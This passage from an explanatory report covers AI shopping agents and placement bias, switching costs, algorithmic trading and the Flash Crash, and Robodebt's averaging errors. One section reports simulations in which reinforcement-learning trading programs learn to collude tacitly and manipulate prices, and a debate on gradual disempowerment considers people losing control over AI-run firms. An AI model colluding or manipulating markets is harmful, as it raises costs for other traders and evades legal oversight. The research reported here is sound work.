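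The researchers also tested what a seller could do about this. They showed an agent the same eight products 200 times in shuffled positions, had a second AI model rewrite one product's description without inventing features, and ran the 200 trials again. The product with the new description gained an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points of market share, depending on the buying model. In three quarters of the cases the new description made no statistically significant difference, but in one it raised a mousepad's share by 21.8 points. Only one seller rewrote its description in each test, so the gains might shrink if every seller did the same.

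ACES did not compare its agents with human shoppers, who also favor the top of a page. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compares 7,000 sessions run with five models to data on real shoppers. The agents looked at more listings than people do, and a low rank did less to reduce a product's chance of inspection than it does with people. Position affected the agents' choices mainly when the model was set to reason only briefly. Delegating shopping to agents might therefore make paid placement less valuable, at least when the agent reasons for longer.

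The exact numbers from any of these studies would probably change with a different model. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), a hotel's place in the list had almost no effect on most models' choices, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favored the first hotel by about 26 percentage points. Allouah and colleagues found that an update to a single model could drastically change which products it bought. The agents that people used on Black Friday run on newer models than the three in the table, so those percentages can't be assumed to apply to Muse. The general tendencies, such as favoring products with a platform's badge, are more likely to last.

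The instability matters because agents of the same type tend to concentrate on the same few products. When ten thousand people shop for themselves, their different habits partly cancel out. If they all use one agent, a software update can move their purchases from one seller to another overnight, with no change in the products or the customers. On Forter's network, Muse alone placed 53% of agent orders in the week of Black Friday.

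### Amazon v. Perplexity

Most agents use a store's ordinary pages, so it matters whether the store can forbid them to. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop from a customer's Amazon account. In March 2026 a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction barring the assistant from those accounts until the court decided the case. An appeals court reversed the injunction on August 4 and refused in September to rehear the matter.

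The dispute is largely about who "accesses" the site. American computer-fraud law, which was written with intruders in mind, prohibits accessing a computer without authorization. Amazon argues that Perplexity accesses its computers whenever the assistant opens a page, and that a customer's permission can't replace Amazon's. The judge who granted the injunction found this persuasive. Perplexity argues that the customer accesses the site through her own account, using the assistant as a tool like any other browser. On this view, the access is authorized because she already has Amazon's permission.

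The reversal is a clear setback for Amazon, but it isn't a final judgment on the claims and doesn't give agents a right to access a store's site. A store may still be able to block agents technically, or argue that a customer who uses one has broken its terms. The outcome could also differ for an agent that runs on its maker's servers instead of in the customer's browser, because such an agent is harder to describe as the customer's own tool.

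### Which businesses let agents in

Amazon has since blocked Muse for violating its conditions of use, although Digiday reports that Amazon is considering lifting the block. Advertising may be one reason for it. Amazon earned $20 billion from advertising services in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $68.5 billion in sales from its online stores, and advertising has much better margins. If Muse buys the boots, Amazon still gets the sale, but nobody looks at the sponsored listings. Amazon therefore partly shares the position of the ad-funded publishers, while a store without an advertising business has much less to lose. Amazon also develops its own shopping agents, so it has a competitive reason to keep Meta's out.

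Walmart plans to give Muse conditional access. MediaNews' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* (2026) describes the rules that Walmart announced in October. Each agent gets a separate profile on the customer's account, and by default the customer approves every purchase. The customer can instead let the agent spend up to a limit, such as $50, $100 or $200, without approval, though Walmart may still ask for approval of purchases under the limit. Agents can't see card details or change the payment method, and Walmart will block any that break the rules.

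United Airlines doesn't let outside agents book flights and says that automated actions could violate federal aviation and transportation rules. JPMorgan Chase has barred outside agents from logging in with customers' credentials. Wells Fargo's terms from November 24 instead make customers responsible for what their authorized agents do.

Much of this variation probably exists because some mistakes are more serious than others. If an agent orders the wrong boots, somebody pays for the return postage. If it sends a customer's savings to the wrong account, the money may be impossible to recover and the bank may face a lawsuit. Legal permission therefore already affects where agents can act online, but hardly affects what they can read.

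The web so far provides much evidence about people letting AI read for them, but little about people letting it buy for them. Google's summaries already reduce visits to publishers' sites by a measurable amount. Agents account for only 0.4% of transactions, so most stores have little reason to change their prices, staff or advertising, and nobody can yet observe how stores would treat customers who let agents choose for them. It is also too early to know whether people who carefully check an agent's first purchase will keep checking as it makes more.

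## Switching costs: how easily people can leave

A shopper whose agent buys the wrong boots can go back to shopping for herself the same day. People can rarely leave a job or the place they live that quickly, which is one of the main reasons to doubt that evidence from the web applies to the rest of society. The difference is smaller than it looks, though, because many people stay with a website they wouldn't choose again, even when changing to another takes almost no effort.

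### When leaving pays

In the simplest model, a person leaves when g × T > C, where g is the expected gain per year, T is the number of years she will benefit and C is the one-off cost of leaving. She recovers that cost after C / g years. The figures below are only illustrative.

| Decision | Gain per year | One-off cost | Time to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | $26 (two minutes saved a week, at $15 an hour) | $0.50 (two minutes in the browser's settings) | 1 week |
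| Job | $3,000 (a 6% raise on $50,000) | $6,000 (applications, interviews, slow first months) | 2 years |
| Country of residence | $8,000 (higher pay minus higher rent) | $100,000 (visa, shipping, language lessons, lost earnings, distance from family) | 12.5 years |

On these figures almost anyone should change search engines. A 30-year-old might emigrate, while a 60-year-old with the same offer probably wouldn't.

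Switching costs can include the effort of filling in forms, a cancellation fee, and the time needed to learn a new system. They can also include the loss of a network, such as friends on a messaging service or colleagues at an old job. Inattention differs from these costs because someone who never compares her options will stay no matter how much she would gain by leaving.

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) include inattention in their model. Some users never reconsider their default, and the others switch if the gain they perceive outweighs the cost. Users may also misjudge a service they have never tried. Suppose that 50 of 100 users would prefer another search engine, and that 34% of users never reconsider their default. Then 33 of the 50 leave and 17 stay, even if switching is free.

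### Paying people to use Bing

Google has about 90% of the search market worldwide. Allcott and colleagues studied how much of that share comes from Google being better than its rivals and how much from it being the default. In March and April 2024 they recruited American desktop users through Prolific, an online survey panel, and had them install a browser extension that recorded their searches. The results cover 1,461 people who kept the extension for two months. Of these, 96% mainly used Google at the start, and the researchers assigned them at random to several groups.

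People in one group had to choose a default search engine and then got instructions for setting it. Only 1.2% of the Google users chose Bing. Since this removed both effort and inattention as obstacles to switching, neither can be the main reason so many people use Google, and most of them think it is better.

The researchers offered another group money to use Bing for two weeks, then required them to make an active choice too. For $10, 58% switched, and 33% of those kept Bing when the payments stopped. That is about 19% of everyone who got the offer, compared with 1.2% of those who chose without trying Bing first. When the researchers later asked people why they had stayed, 66% said Bing was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it.

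A third group could earn $10 by using Bing for only two days, and then heard nothing more about it. Among those who accepted, Bing's share of searches fell to 66% after a week and was still 46% after two months. Of those still using Bing, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found switching back too much effort.

Allcott and colleagues estimate from the differences between the groups that the switching cost is negligible, at less than half a cent per two weeks of use, but that 34% of users are permanently inattentive. "Inattentive" probably also covers some procrastination, since the people who found it too much effort to change the setting had already changed it once, two months earlier.

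A default therefore retains users who would rather leave and also keeps people from learning about the alternatives. When Allcott and colleagues simulated a market without switching costs, inattention or mistaken beliefs, Bing's share rose from 11% to 24%, which would still leave Google with most of the market. Making Bing the default in every browser would raise its share by 39 percentage points, but it would cost users $73 each per year, because many who strongly prefer Google would never switch back.

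The experiment covered only desktop computers, and changing a default may be harder on a phone. People who answer surveys for money may also be unusually willing to change search engines for $10.

### Health plans, jobs and homes

Ignoring search engines might be sensible, since removing all the frictions in the simulation was worth only about $6 a year to the average user. Health insurance involves much more money. The economist Benjamin Handel studied an American employer whose staff kept their existing health plan unless they changed it, and describes the results in LSE's *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014). One year, the premium for the most comprehensive plan rose. New employees, who had to choose a plan, were much less likely to take it than employees hired a year earlier, many of whom already had it as their default. The two groups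 had about 1,500 people each and were almost identical demographically, so different needs can't easily explain the gap. Handel estimates that inertia cost employees an average of $2,032 a year.

That is more than 300 times the figure for search, so high stakes alone evidently don't make people attentive. Inertia, as Handel defines it, includes the hassle of changing plans as well as inattention, but the hassle would have to be extraordinary to justify losing $2,000 every year.

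Higher pay is often not enough to make people change jobs. In *Why Workers Stay*, Caldwell, Haegele and Heining (2025) asked nearly 10,000 full-time German workers to name firms where they might apply, then presented hypothetical offers from those firms at randomly chosen rates of pay. Even with a 20% raise, 39% preferred to stay where they were.

Caldwell and colleagues put the cost of switching at 7% of annual pay for firms that workers had named and 18% for large employers that the researchers picked. A typical worker offered a raise of that size would be indifferent between moving and staying. Because the raise is paid every year, 7% adds up to $17,500 for someone on $50,000 who expects to stay five years, almost three times the illustrative cost in the table. Adjusting for distance to the firm lowers the 18% to 11%. But when the researchers told workers to assume the same commute, the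 cost of moving to a firm they had named was still 6%. Asked why people are reluctant to change employers, workers most often chose personal ties, followed by a general dislike of change, with a lack of opportunities last.

People might behave differently with a real offer in hand, but the answers imply about the same sensitivity to pay as studies of actual job moves. Those studies suggest that a firm that cuts pay by 10% can expect to lose only about 30% of its workers. The gain from leaving also depends on the economy. ADP Research reports that employers are hiring more selectively and that job changers no longer get the large raises that were common just after the pandemic.

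Moving to a new home costs even more. In *New Developments in Understanding Why People Don't Move*, Ransom (2026) reports estimates of the average cost within the United States that range from $54,000 to $312,000. Moving abroad usually also requires a visa, and often learning a language. But Ransom argues that much of what economists have called a moving cost is attachment to a place. In a survey he cites, 47% of people described themselves as rooted where they live, 42% as open to moving, and 11% as stuck, meaning they wanted to leave but couldn't. The estimated cost of moving was more than five times as high for the rooted as for either of the other groups.

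Being rooted is better for a person than being stuck, but the two have much the same effect for a local government or an employer, because services or pay can get much worse before either kind of person leaves.

### Two effects of easy exit

Automation spreads more easily when people can try an automated service without giving up much. Muse gained its millions of users in under three months, faster than any employer or city could recruit that many people.

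When switching is easy, people can also punish a bad service quickly by leaving. Suppose a search engine becomes clearly worse than its rival for all 100 of its users. Allcott and colleagues estimate that users who aren't permanently inattentive have an 82% chance of reconsidering their choice in any two weeks. About 54 people would then leave within two weeks and 64 within four, while the 34 who are permanently inattentive would never leave. If a health plan that people can change only once a year became clearly worse, all 100 might have to wait months to leave.

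High switching costs slow the correction of bad automation, but they slow automation itself only when it depends on people choosing the automated service. If an insurer's customers rarely compare plans, a new, automated competitor will attract them slowly. But the same insurer can quickly automate its own claims decisions, and few customers will leave if the decisions get worse. People claiming government benefits usually can't leave at all. Some changes could therefore happen as fast outside the web as on it, with less pressure to correct mistakes.

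Even when people can leave easily, they don't necessarily leave a product that gets worse, either. Allcott and colleagues paid people $10 to use Bing and, for some of them, secretly reversed the order of the results on each page. Those people clicked the top result much less often and rated Bing lower than others did. But when they later had to choose a search engine, Bing's share was only about 3.4 percentage points lower among them, a difference that could be due to chance. The data are consistent with a fall of up to 9 points, but even that would be a mild response to having the worst links at the top of the page.

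Health insurance provides some evidence that sellers would charge less if more customers paid attention and shopped around. *Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* models California's public insurance exchange, where four firms dominate, and estimates that eliminating inertia would lower average premiums by 13.2%.

Handel's work suggests that better individual choices of health plan can damage the market as a whole. Healthy people who stay in a generous plan out of habit help to pay for the sick people in it. If they all leave for cheaper plans, the generous plan's premium rises and may become unaffordable for those who need the plan most. California's exchange limits this problem by compensating insurers that have sicker customers, and the estimated benefits of removing inertia are much smaller without that compensation.

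### How agents change the cost of leaving

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that agents can carry out an entire switch between providers, including converting a customer's records and testing that everything works with the new one. Lock-in would disappear where this work was all that kept customers from leaving. Agents would also make it easier to use several competing platforms at once. Companies can bar agents, as Amazon has barred Muse, but the paper predicts that such bans will be hard to enforce because an agent can scroll and click like a person.

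Agents' effect on inattention could matter more. An agent can compare health plans every year without forgetting, and Handel's estimate suggests this would be worth about $2,000 a year to the average employee he studied, if the agent chose well. It can do much less about having to leave colleagues or relatives behind. Agents are therefore likely to lower switching costs most for insurance, banking and subscriptions, and least for jobs and homes.

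Companies that supply agents have an incentive to make them hard to leave. An assistant that has worked for someone for two years knows her shoe size, her doctor's name and how she likes her emails written, and a new one has to learn all of it again. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that switching becomes psychologically as well as practically harder when the memory includes intimate disclosures, and that this strengthens the leading firms. *AI agents* (July 2026), from the French competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence, describes how stored histories make it harder to change agents in a market where OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together hold more than 84%. It also warns that large technology companies can build their own agents into phones and browsers, or restrict rival agents' access to their services.

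There is little direct evidence yet that users are locked in. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% relied on different assistants for different tasks. The rest may be content with the one they have, as most Google users were when Allcott and colleagues asked them to choose a search engine.

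The French regulator recommends letting users take their histories with them, which would make it easier to leave. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* also says portability should weaken lock-in. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) goes further and argues for agents that run on the user's own device, keep the user's data there and can move with the user between platforms. Either approach would reduce the work of teaching a new assistant, but neither would do much for people who never think about switching.

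For search, Allcott and colleagues suggest making a rival people's default for a while and then asking them to choose. In their simulation, this cut Google's share by 15 percentage points and left users about as well off as before. It might work less well for AI assistants, because the trial assistant would build up its own memories, which would also be hard to leave behind by the time the user had to choose.

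## Algorithmic trading in stock markets

Programs have traded with each other on financial exchanges for much longer than AI agents have shopped online. In algorithmic trading, a program decides the timing, price or size of orders without a person approving each one. Such programs did much of the trading in some American markets by 2010, so there is a long record of how these markets work, how they fail and how quickly people repair them.

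### Order books and fast traders

An electronic exchange keeps an order book, a list of the offers to buy or sell that nobody has accepted yet. If the highest offer to buy a company's shares is $20.00 and the lowest offer to sell is $20.02, for 500 shares, a buyer who wants 100 shares right away pays $20.02 each. A buyer who wants 600 takes all 500 and buys the last 100 at the next price, perhaps $20.03. Large orders therefore move prices, and move them further when the book has few offers.

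Buyers and sellers seldom arrive at the same moment, so market makers offer to trade with both, for example buying at $20.00 and selling at $20.02. They earn the two-cent gap, called the spread, but lose money if the price falls before they can resell. High-frequency traders often do similar work with computers that trade within thousandths or millionths of a second. Speed matters because many exchanges fill the earliest order first when several have the same price.

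Official figures for high-frequency traders' share of the market are old. Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* (2016) cites estimates of roughly 55% of share trading in the United States and 40% in Europe. CMS's *ESMA* (2014), a law firm's note on a study by the EU's markets regulator, puts the share at between 24% and 43% of the value traded in 100 European stocks in May 2013, depending on the method. The two American market regulators had not defined high-frequency trading by 2016, which makes it difficult to measure. The share for all algorithmic trading must be higher, because it also includes trading such as a pension fund's use of a program to spread one large order over a day.

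A large share of trading doesn't imply a large share of ownership. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) covers trading in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. In early May 2010, about 2.4 million of these contracts, each worth about $50,000, changed hands on an average day. Around 15 high-frequency accounts made up 34% of this volume, or about 820,000 contracts, but together they never held more than about 4,000 at once. Like bot counts for websites, trading volume measures activity and is a poor guide to who ends up owning what.

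### The Flash Crash

On May 6, 2010, American share prices were already falling because of worries about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. Two minutes later, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 of the contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further fall in the shares it owned. The staffs of two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed what followed in a report, which *Flash Crash report released* (2010) summarizes. They didn't name the seller, but the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed. The company said it had not intended to disrupt the market (CNNMoney, 2010).

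The company used a program that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, instead of asking a broker to find buyers or having its staff enter the orders by hand. The program sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

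A rule of this kind works as long as high volume means that many people want to own the contracts. If 50,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 4,500 in the next. If fast traders double that volume by trading the contracts among themselves, the program sells 9,000, even though no more people want to keep them.

High-frequency traders were probably among the first buyers, and they built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these, while trading nearly 140,000 in total, and the price fell by about 3%. They then began rapidly reselling contracts to one another, which the regulators called a "hot-potato" effect. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their net holding. By then, offers to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their morning level.

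At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades could take place until an auction set a new opening price. New buyers appeared and the price began to recover. Kirilenko and colleagues calculate in a 2014 draft of their study that the price had fallen 5.1% in about 13 minutes and then rose 6.4% in the next 23 minutes.

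The selling program ran until about 2:51. It sold 35,000 contracts while the price was falling, so it must have sold the other 40,000 while the price was rising. The size of the order alone therefore can't explain the crash; the shortage of buyers also mattered. In the 13 minutes before the pause, investors who meant to hold their positions sold about 30,000 more contracts than similar investors bought. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders and market makers together never held more than 6,000, so other traders had to buy most of the excess. Many of them bought futures and sold shares at the same time, which spread the fall to the stock market.

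High-frequency traders followed much the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before it. The 2014 draft concludes that they didn't cause the crash but made it worse by selling ahead of slower traders. The same strategy can do little harm on a calm day but deepen a fall when buyers are scarce.

The stock market took longer to recover. Many firms had set their programs to stop trading after an extreme price move so that staff could check what was happening. Staff had to work out whether the prices were errors and whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and some feared a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about. Some firms withdrew completely. Others switched to manual trading but couldn't keep up with a nearly tenfold increase in volume.

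With so few real offers left, some orders were matched with "stub quotes", placeholder offers at absurd prices that market makers posted only to satisfy a rule. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Prices had mostly returned to normal by 3 p.m., but more than 20,000 trades had been made at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. Many came from ordinary customers, including some who had left instructions to sell automatically if a price fell far enough. After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator, FINRA, agreed to cancel all these trades.

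### Pauses, price bands and broker checks

The first new safeguard was modeled on the pause in Chicago. PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* describes a six-month trial running until December 2010. During the trial, trading in any S&P 500 stock stopped for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% or more in the previous five minutes.

A halt of this kind begins only after the price has moved, and a single mistaken trade can trigger it. In April 2011 the exchanges therefore proposed replacing it with what a 2019 SEC order calls a "limit up-limit down" mechanism, which prevents trades outside a band around the stock's recent price. According to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*, the band was 5% for large stocks and 10% for most others, and twice as wide around the opening and close of trading. With a 5% band, a stock that had been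 trading at about $40 could not be sold for less than $38.

Other rules apply before an order reaches the exchange. Kelley Drye's *SEC Approves SRO Proposals to Address Extraordinary Volatility in Individual Stocks* reports that brokers must have risk controls in place before giving customers access to the market, and that new quoting standards effectively banned stub quotes. Broker checks can catch an order with three extra zeros, but they might not have stopped the sale on May 6, because the customer intended to sell 75,000 contracts.

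The safeguards have also caused trouble. On August 24, 2015, after a fall in Asian markets, many exchange-traded funds briefly sold at prices far out of line with the value of their holdings. Pollackov (2017), in *SEC Moves to Amend Circuit Breaker Rules*, attributes this partly to a breakdown of the mechanisms meant to prevent it. He worked for a company that sells such funds, so he had an interest in blaming the rules, but the SEC did change them within a year. Supervisors are still adjusting their approach, and in February the EU regulator ESMA (2026) published guidance on checks before trading, on testing, and on the use of AI in trading programs.

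Correction was faster than in most institutions. The pause took effect within seconds, the exchanges cancelled the worst trades after the close, and the first new rule followed within weeks, whereas correcting automated decisions in government can take years. This was possible because everybody could see the prices, the exchanges had records of each trade, and a cancelled trade leaves little lasting damage. It also helped that the people who lost money included large investors whom regulators could hardly ignore. A slower or less visible harm, such as a small extra cost on every trade, wouldn't set off any of these safeguards.

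### Lower trading costs and their price

On most days, algorithms seem to have made trading cheaper. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, found that algorithmic trading lowered trading costs. If the spread between the buying and selling prices of a $20 share falls from two cents to one, someone who buys 1,000 shares and immediately sells them loses $10 instead of $20. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concludes that algorithmic trading has improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, though some types may make periods of stress worse.

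Speed also has a cost. When good news arrives, a market maker who offers shares at $20.02 wants to cancel the offer, and a faster trader wants to buy at that price before she cancels. If the shares are now worth $20.10 and the faster trader buys first, the market maker loses eight cents a share. She has to recover such losses, most likely by widening the spread for everyone. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, found that races like this impose a cost on trading.

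Kirilenko and colleagues found a pattern consistent with such races in the days before the crash. When high-frequency traders were net buyers in a given second, the price rose in the next second and stayed higher for the following 20. The average high-frequency account traded about 30 times as often as the average market maker. But the researchers couldn't directly estimate what this cost market makers because, according to the 2014 draft, the CFTC ended academic access to the data after their first results came out.

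Algorithms can also discourage research into companies, as Weller found in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, probably because research pays only if the investor can buy before the price reflects what she has learned. Say she spends $100,000 to discover that a $20 share is worth $22. Buying 100,000 shares at $20 would earn her $200,000. If fast programs detect her orders and push her average price up to $21.20, she earns only $80,000, which is less than the research cost, and next time she may not do it. Prices would then contain less information about companies, even though they would respond faster to public information.

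These findings are compatible. Someone who trades a few times a year probably gains a little from narrower spreads, even if races keep them wider than they could be. The loss of research is harder for investors to notice, because they don't know what the missing research would have found.

### Programs that learn to hold back

The program behind the 2010 sale followed a rule that people had written. Newer programs can find their own strategies by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2024) simulates a market in which several such programs trade against one another.

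In the simulation, a few speculators know what an asset is worth. Other traders buy and sell at random, which is called noise, and a market maker sets the price. Each speculator is a simple learning program. It keeps a table of the payoff it expects from each action in each situation, usually picks the action with the highest expected payoff, occasionally tries another, and updates the table after every trade.

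Speculators can earn more if they all trade less. Suppose, for illustration, that two speculators know a share is worth $10 more than its price, and that every 1,000 shares they buy between them raise the price for both by $1. If they compete, each buys 3,333 shares and earns about $11,100. If each buys only 2,500, each earns $12,500. But if one cheats by buying 3,750 while the other still buys 2,500, the cheater earns about $14,100. Because each can gain by cheating, restraint normally requires an agreement, and such agreements are usually illegal.

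The programs in the simulation learned to hold back without communicating, in two ways. When there was little noise from random trades, they learned what economists call a price-trigger strategy. Each program can see the price but not the others' orders. In the example, cheating raises the price by $6.25 instead of $5. If the programs respond to such a jump by trading aggressively for a while, the cheating program gains about $1,560 once and then loses about $1,390 in each round of punishment, so two rounds make cheating unprofitable. The strategy fails if random trades regularly move the price by several dollars, because the programs then can't tell cheating from chance.

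When there was a lot of noise, the programs traded less aggressively because of a flaw in how they learned. Suppose a program estimates that an aggressive trade will earn $10, tries one at an unlucky moment and loses $70. If it gives each new result a weight of 10%, its estimate falls to $2. It then avoids aggressive trades, so the low estimate can last because the program rarely gets new results to correct it. After a lucky gain, it would repeat the trade, and later results would bring the estimate back down.

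Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Both made trading more expensive for others and prices less informative. The second is hardly collusion in the ordinary sense, since no threat of punishment enforces it, and it depends on the speculators using equally naive programs. A single firm with a better program could probably profit by trading aggressively. The first mechanism may be harder to break, because a speculator that deviates faces punishment.

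In *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (2026), Wharton School economist Goldstein also describes a follow-up study in which programs that can plan ahead learned to manipulate prices. When an asset's value rises, the programs buy until its price has risen too far, which attracts traders who buy whatever has recently gone up. The programs then sell to these traders as the price returns to its proper level.

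According to *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), inflating a bubble together is harder to coordinate than holding back. Once the price is far too high, each speculator is tempted to sell before the others do. If no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish anyone who defects. The programs overcame both problems without communicating, and they destabilized the market when many other traders were following price trends.

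Regulators would struggle to prosecute any of this under current practice, which relies on evidence of communication or intent. That approach makes sense for people, who rarely manage to collude without talking to each other, but Goldstein suggests it may have to change for programs.

### Whether the simulations apply to real markets

External validity is the extent to which a finding from one setting holds in another. Goldstein argues that it is much less of a concern in experiments on AI agents than in experiments on people. A student in a laboratory may behave differently because she knows that researchers are watching, but a program doesn't distinguish a simulation from a real market. He therefore considers the results quite credible as evidence about real markets.

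The trading programs in these studies are tables of numbers with rules for updating them, and they would respond to the same prices in the same way anywhere. Researchers can also repeat such experiments thousands of times with few resources.

But external validity also depends on whether the real market resembles the simulated one, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. Goldstein reports that the programs earned collusive profits when noise was low or high, but not in between. Applying this result to a real exchange would require knowing how much noise it has and whether its traders use similar programs. Dou and colleagues deliberately used simple programs that considered only the previous period's price and asset value, and they describe their study as qualitative and a proof of concept. Results can also change with the software. In the simulated shop described earlier, an update to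 one AI model drastically changed what it bought.

Goldstein acknowledges that no data are available on which traders use which algorithms. He expects people to stay in the market because they have information that programs lack, but the published results come from a market in which every informed speculator is a program. He is still studying how people and programs interact.

The simulations are therefore good evidence that programs can learn to collude without communicating, but weak evidence about how often they do. Dou and colleagues report that Gary Gensler, as chair of the SEC, said there was evidence of machines in high-frequency trading beginning to cooperate on their own. To check this, researchers would need trading records that identify the type of program behind each order. They could then compare markets before and after learning programs arrived, and see whether traders became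 less aggressive where the simulations predict it.

### Who owns the shares

Automated trading has clearly decoupled the work of buying and selling, and most of the small decisions involved, from people, but people still own the assets and the firms. When a program sells a mutual fund's futures, the gain or loss belongs to the fund's investors, and a high-frequency trading firm's profits go to the people who own it.

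In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the notes mentioned earlier, Tom Davidson expects people without wages to live on income from capital. Even if AI systems earned wages, he argues, competition might drive those wages down to little more than the cost of running the systems, because they are easy to copy. Most income would then still go to owners of capital. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people.

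Davidson sketches a way to make this last. The state would give everyone money from taxes on AI, and by law they would have to invest it and could spend only the returns. People would then have an income without the state redistributing again each year. The initial sums would have to be large, since an income of $30,000 a year requires $600,000 per person at an assumed annual return of 5%.

Trading offers some support for the first part of Davidson's argument. Programs have done much of the trading in the stock market for well over a decade, but ownership of shares has not passed from people to software. Some money has probably moved from slower traders to faster ones, but that is a shift among people. Davidson considers it much more likely that wealth will become concentrated among a few people than that everyone will lose it.

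Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied in the comments that owning shares may not protect people through such a large change. Broad index funds, which buy a little of every large listed company, might miss much of the growth in a rapidly changing economy. Property rights and taxes also depend on a state to enforce them. Another commenter points out that a worker who loses her savings today can still earn wages, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may have nothing to live on. Everyone would be in the pensioner's position if they all lived on investments.

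Kulveit adds that people can own something in name without controlling it. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and centuries ago the king had a say in how officials collected taxes and could spend the money himself. Today the king has almost no influence over either. Shareholders of companies run entirely by AI might similarly lose control, and receive dividends only as long as others chose to pay them.

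Davidson answered that people could have AI systems invest for them instead of relying on index funds. He added that property already depends completely on the state. A commenter objected that most Americans and Canadians could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, even with an AI adviser. Anthropic has since gone public, so the example is partly out of date, but people who couldn't buy its shares until November 2026 missed its earlier growth.

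Like other present-day examples, the history of trading can't settle this part of the dispute, because it comes from societies that still needed people's work. But the aftermath of the Flash Crash shows how much ownership depended on the people who enforced the rules. Programs had sold some investors' shares for a penny each, exactly as instructed. Those investors got their shares back only because the exchanges and FINRA agreed to cancel the trades.

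## Automated benefit decisions: Robodebt and similar systems

Australia's government took more than four years to stop Robodebt, a program that billed people for welfare payments they had been entitled to receive. After the Flash Crash, by contrast, the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades the same day. Robodebt is one of the best-documented failures of automated bureaucracy, meaning public administration in which software makes or largely determines decisions about individuals. Most of the evidence comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes.

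### From an official's check to an automatic debt

Australians on income support had to report their earnings every two weeks, and the more they earned in a fortnight, the less benefit they received for that fortnight. If tax records later suggested that someone had earned more than she reported, the agency had to find out whether it had overpaid her.

Before Robodebt, a compliance officer checked a discrepancy by contacting the recipient, reading her file and, if necessary, requiring her employer to supply information. If the officer decided that the recipient owed money, she could appeal to a tribunal. These checks took a lot of staff time, and the agency reviewed only about 20,000 discrepancies for each year of records, according to extracts from the Commission's report in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

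Under Robodebt, software compared the two sets of records and sent her a letter asking her to explain any difference online. If she didn't reply, or the agency didn't accept her explanation, it used the tax figure to calculate a debt. Each extra case now cost very little, so the government planned to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three years, about 14 times as many as officers had reviewed for those years. The Commission thought the earlier reviews had probably found most of the money.

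The automated system also shifted the burden of proof from the agency's officers to claimants, who had to show that they didn't owe the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier that nobody had told them to keep. If they failed, the agency could take the money from their current benefits or tax refunds.

### How averaging created false debts

The tax office had records of what each employer paid a person over a year, but not of what she earned each fortnight. Robodebt estimated her fortnightly earnings by dividing the total evenly.

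Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and spends the other half on benefits, correctly reporting that she has no earnings. Her income for the year is 13 × A$2,000, or A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the full benefit is A$540 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

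| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$540 |
| Benefit payable on averaged earnings | A$90 | A$90 |
| Alleged overpayment | none | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the alleged overpayment comes to A$5,850. The 10% penalty that the agency routinely added raises it to A$6,435, although she owes nothing. If the agency had applied averaging consistently, it would also have found her eligible for A$90 in each fortnight she worked. But it checked only the fortnights when she had received benefits, and looked only for overpayments.

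Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year. It can also work if the employer recorded exactly when the job began and ended, because the agency often spread the income over the period the employer gave. It fails for casual workers whose hours change from week to week, and many people on benefits work this way. Barnold Law (2022) quotes one such worker, who told a Senate committee that the agency had advised her to guess her fortnightly earnings, then sent her a huge debt and wouldn't change it when she produced payslips.

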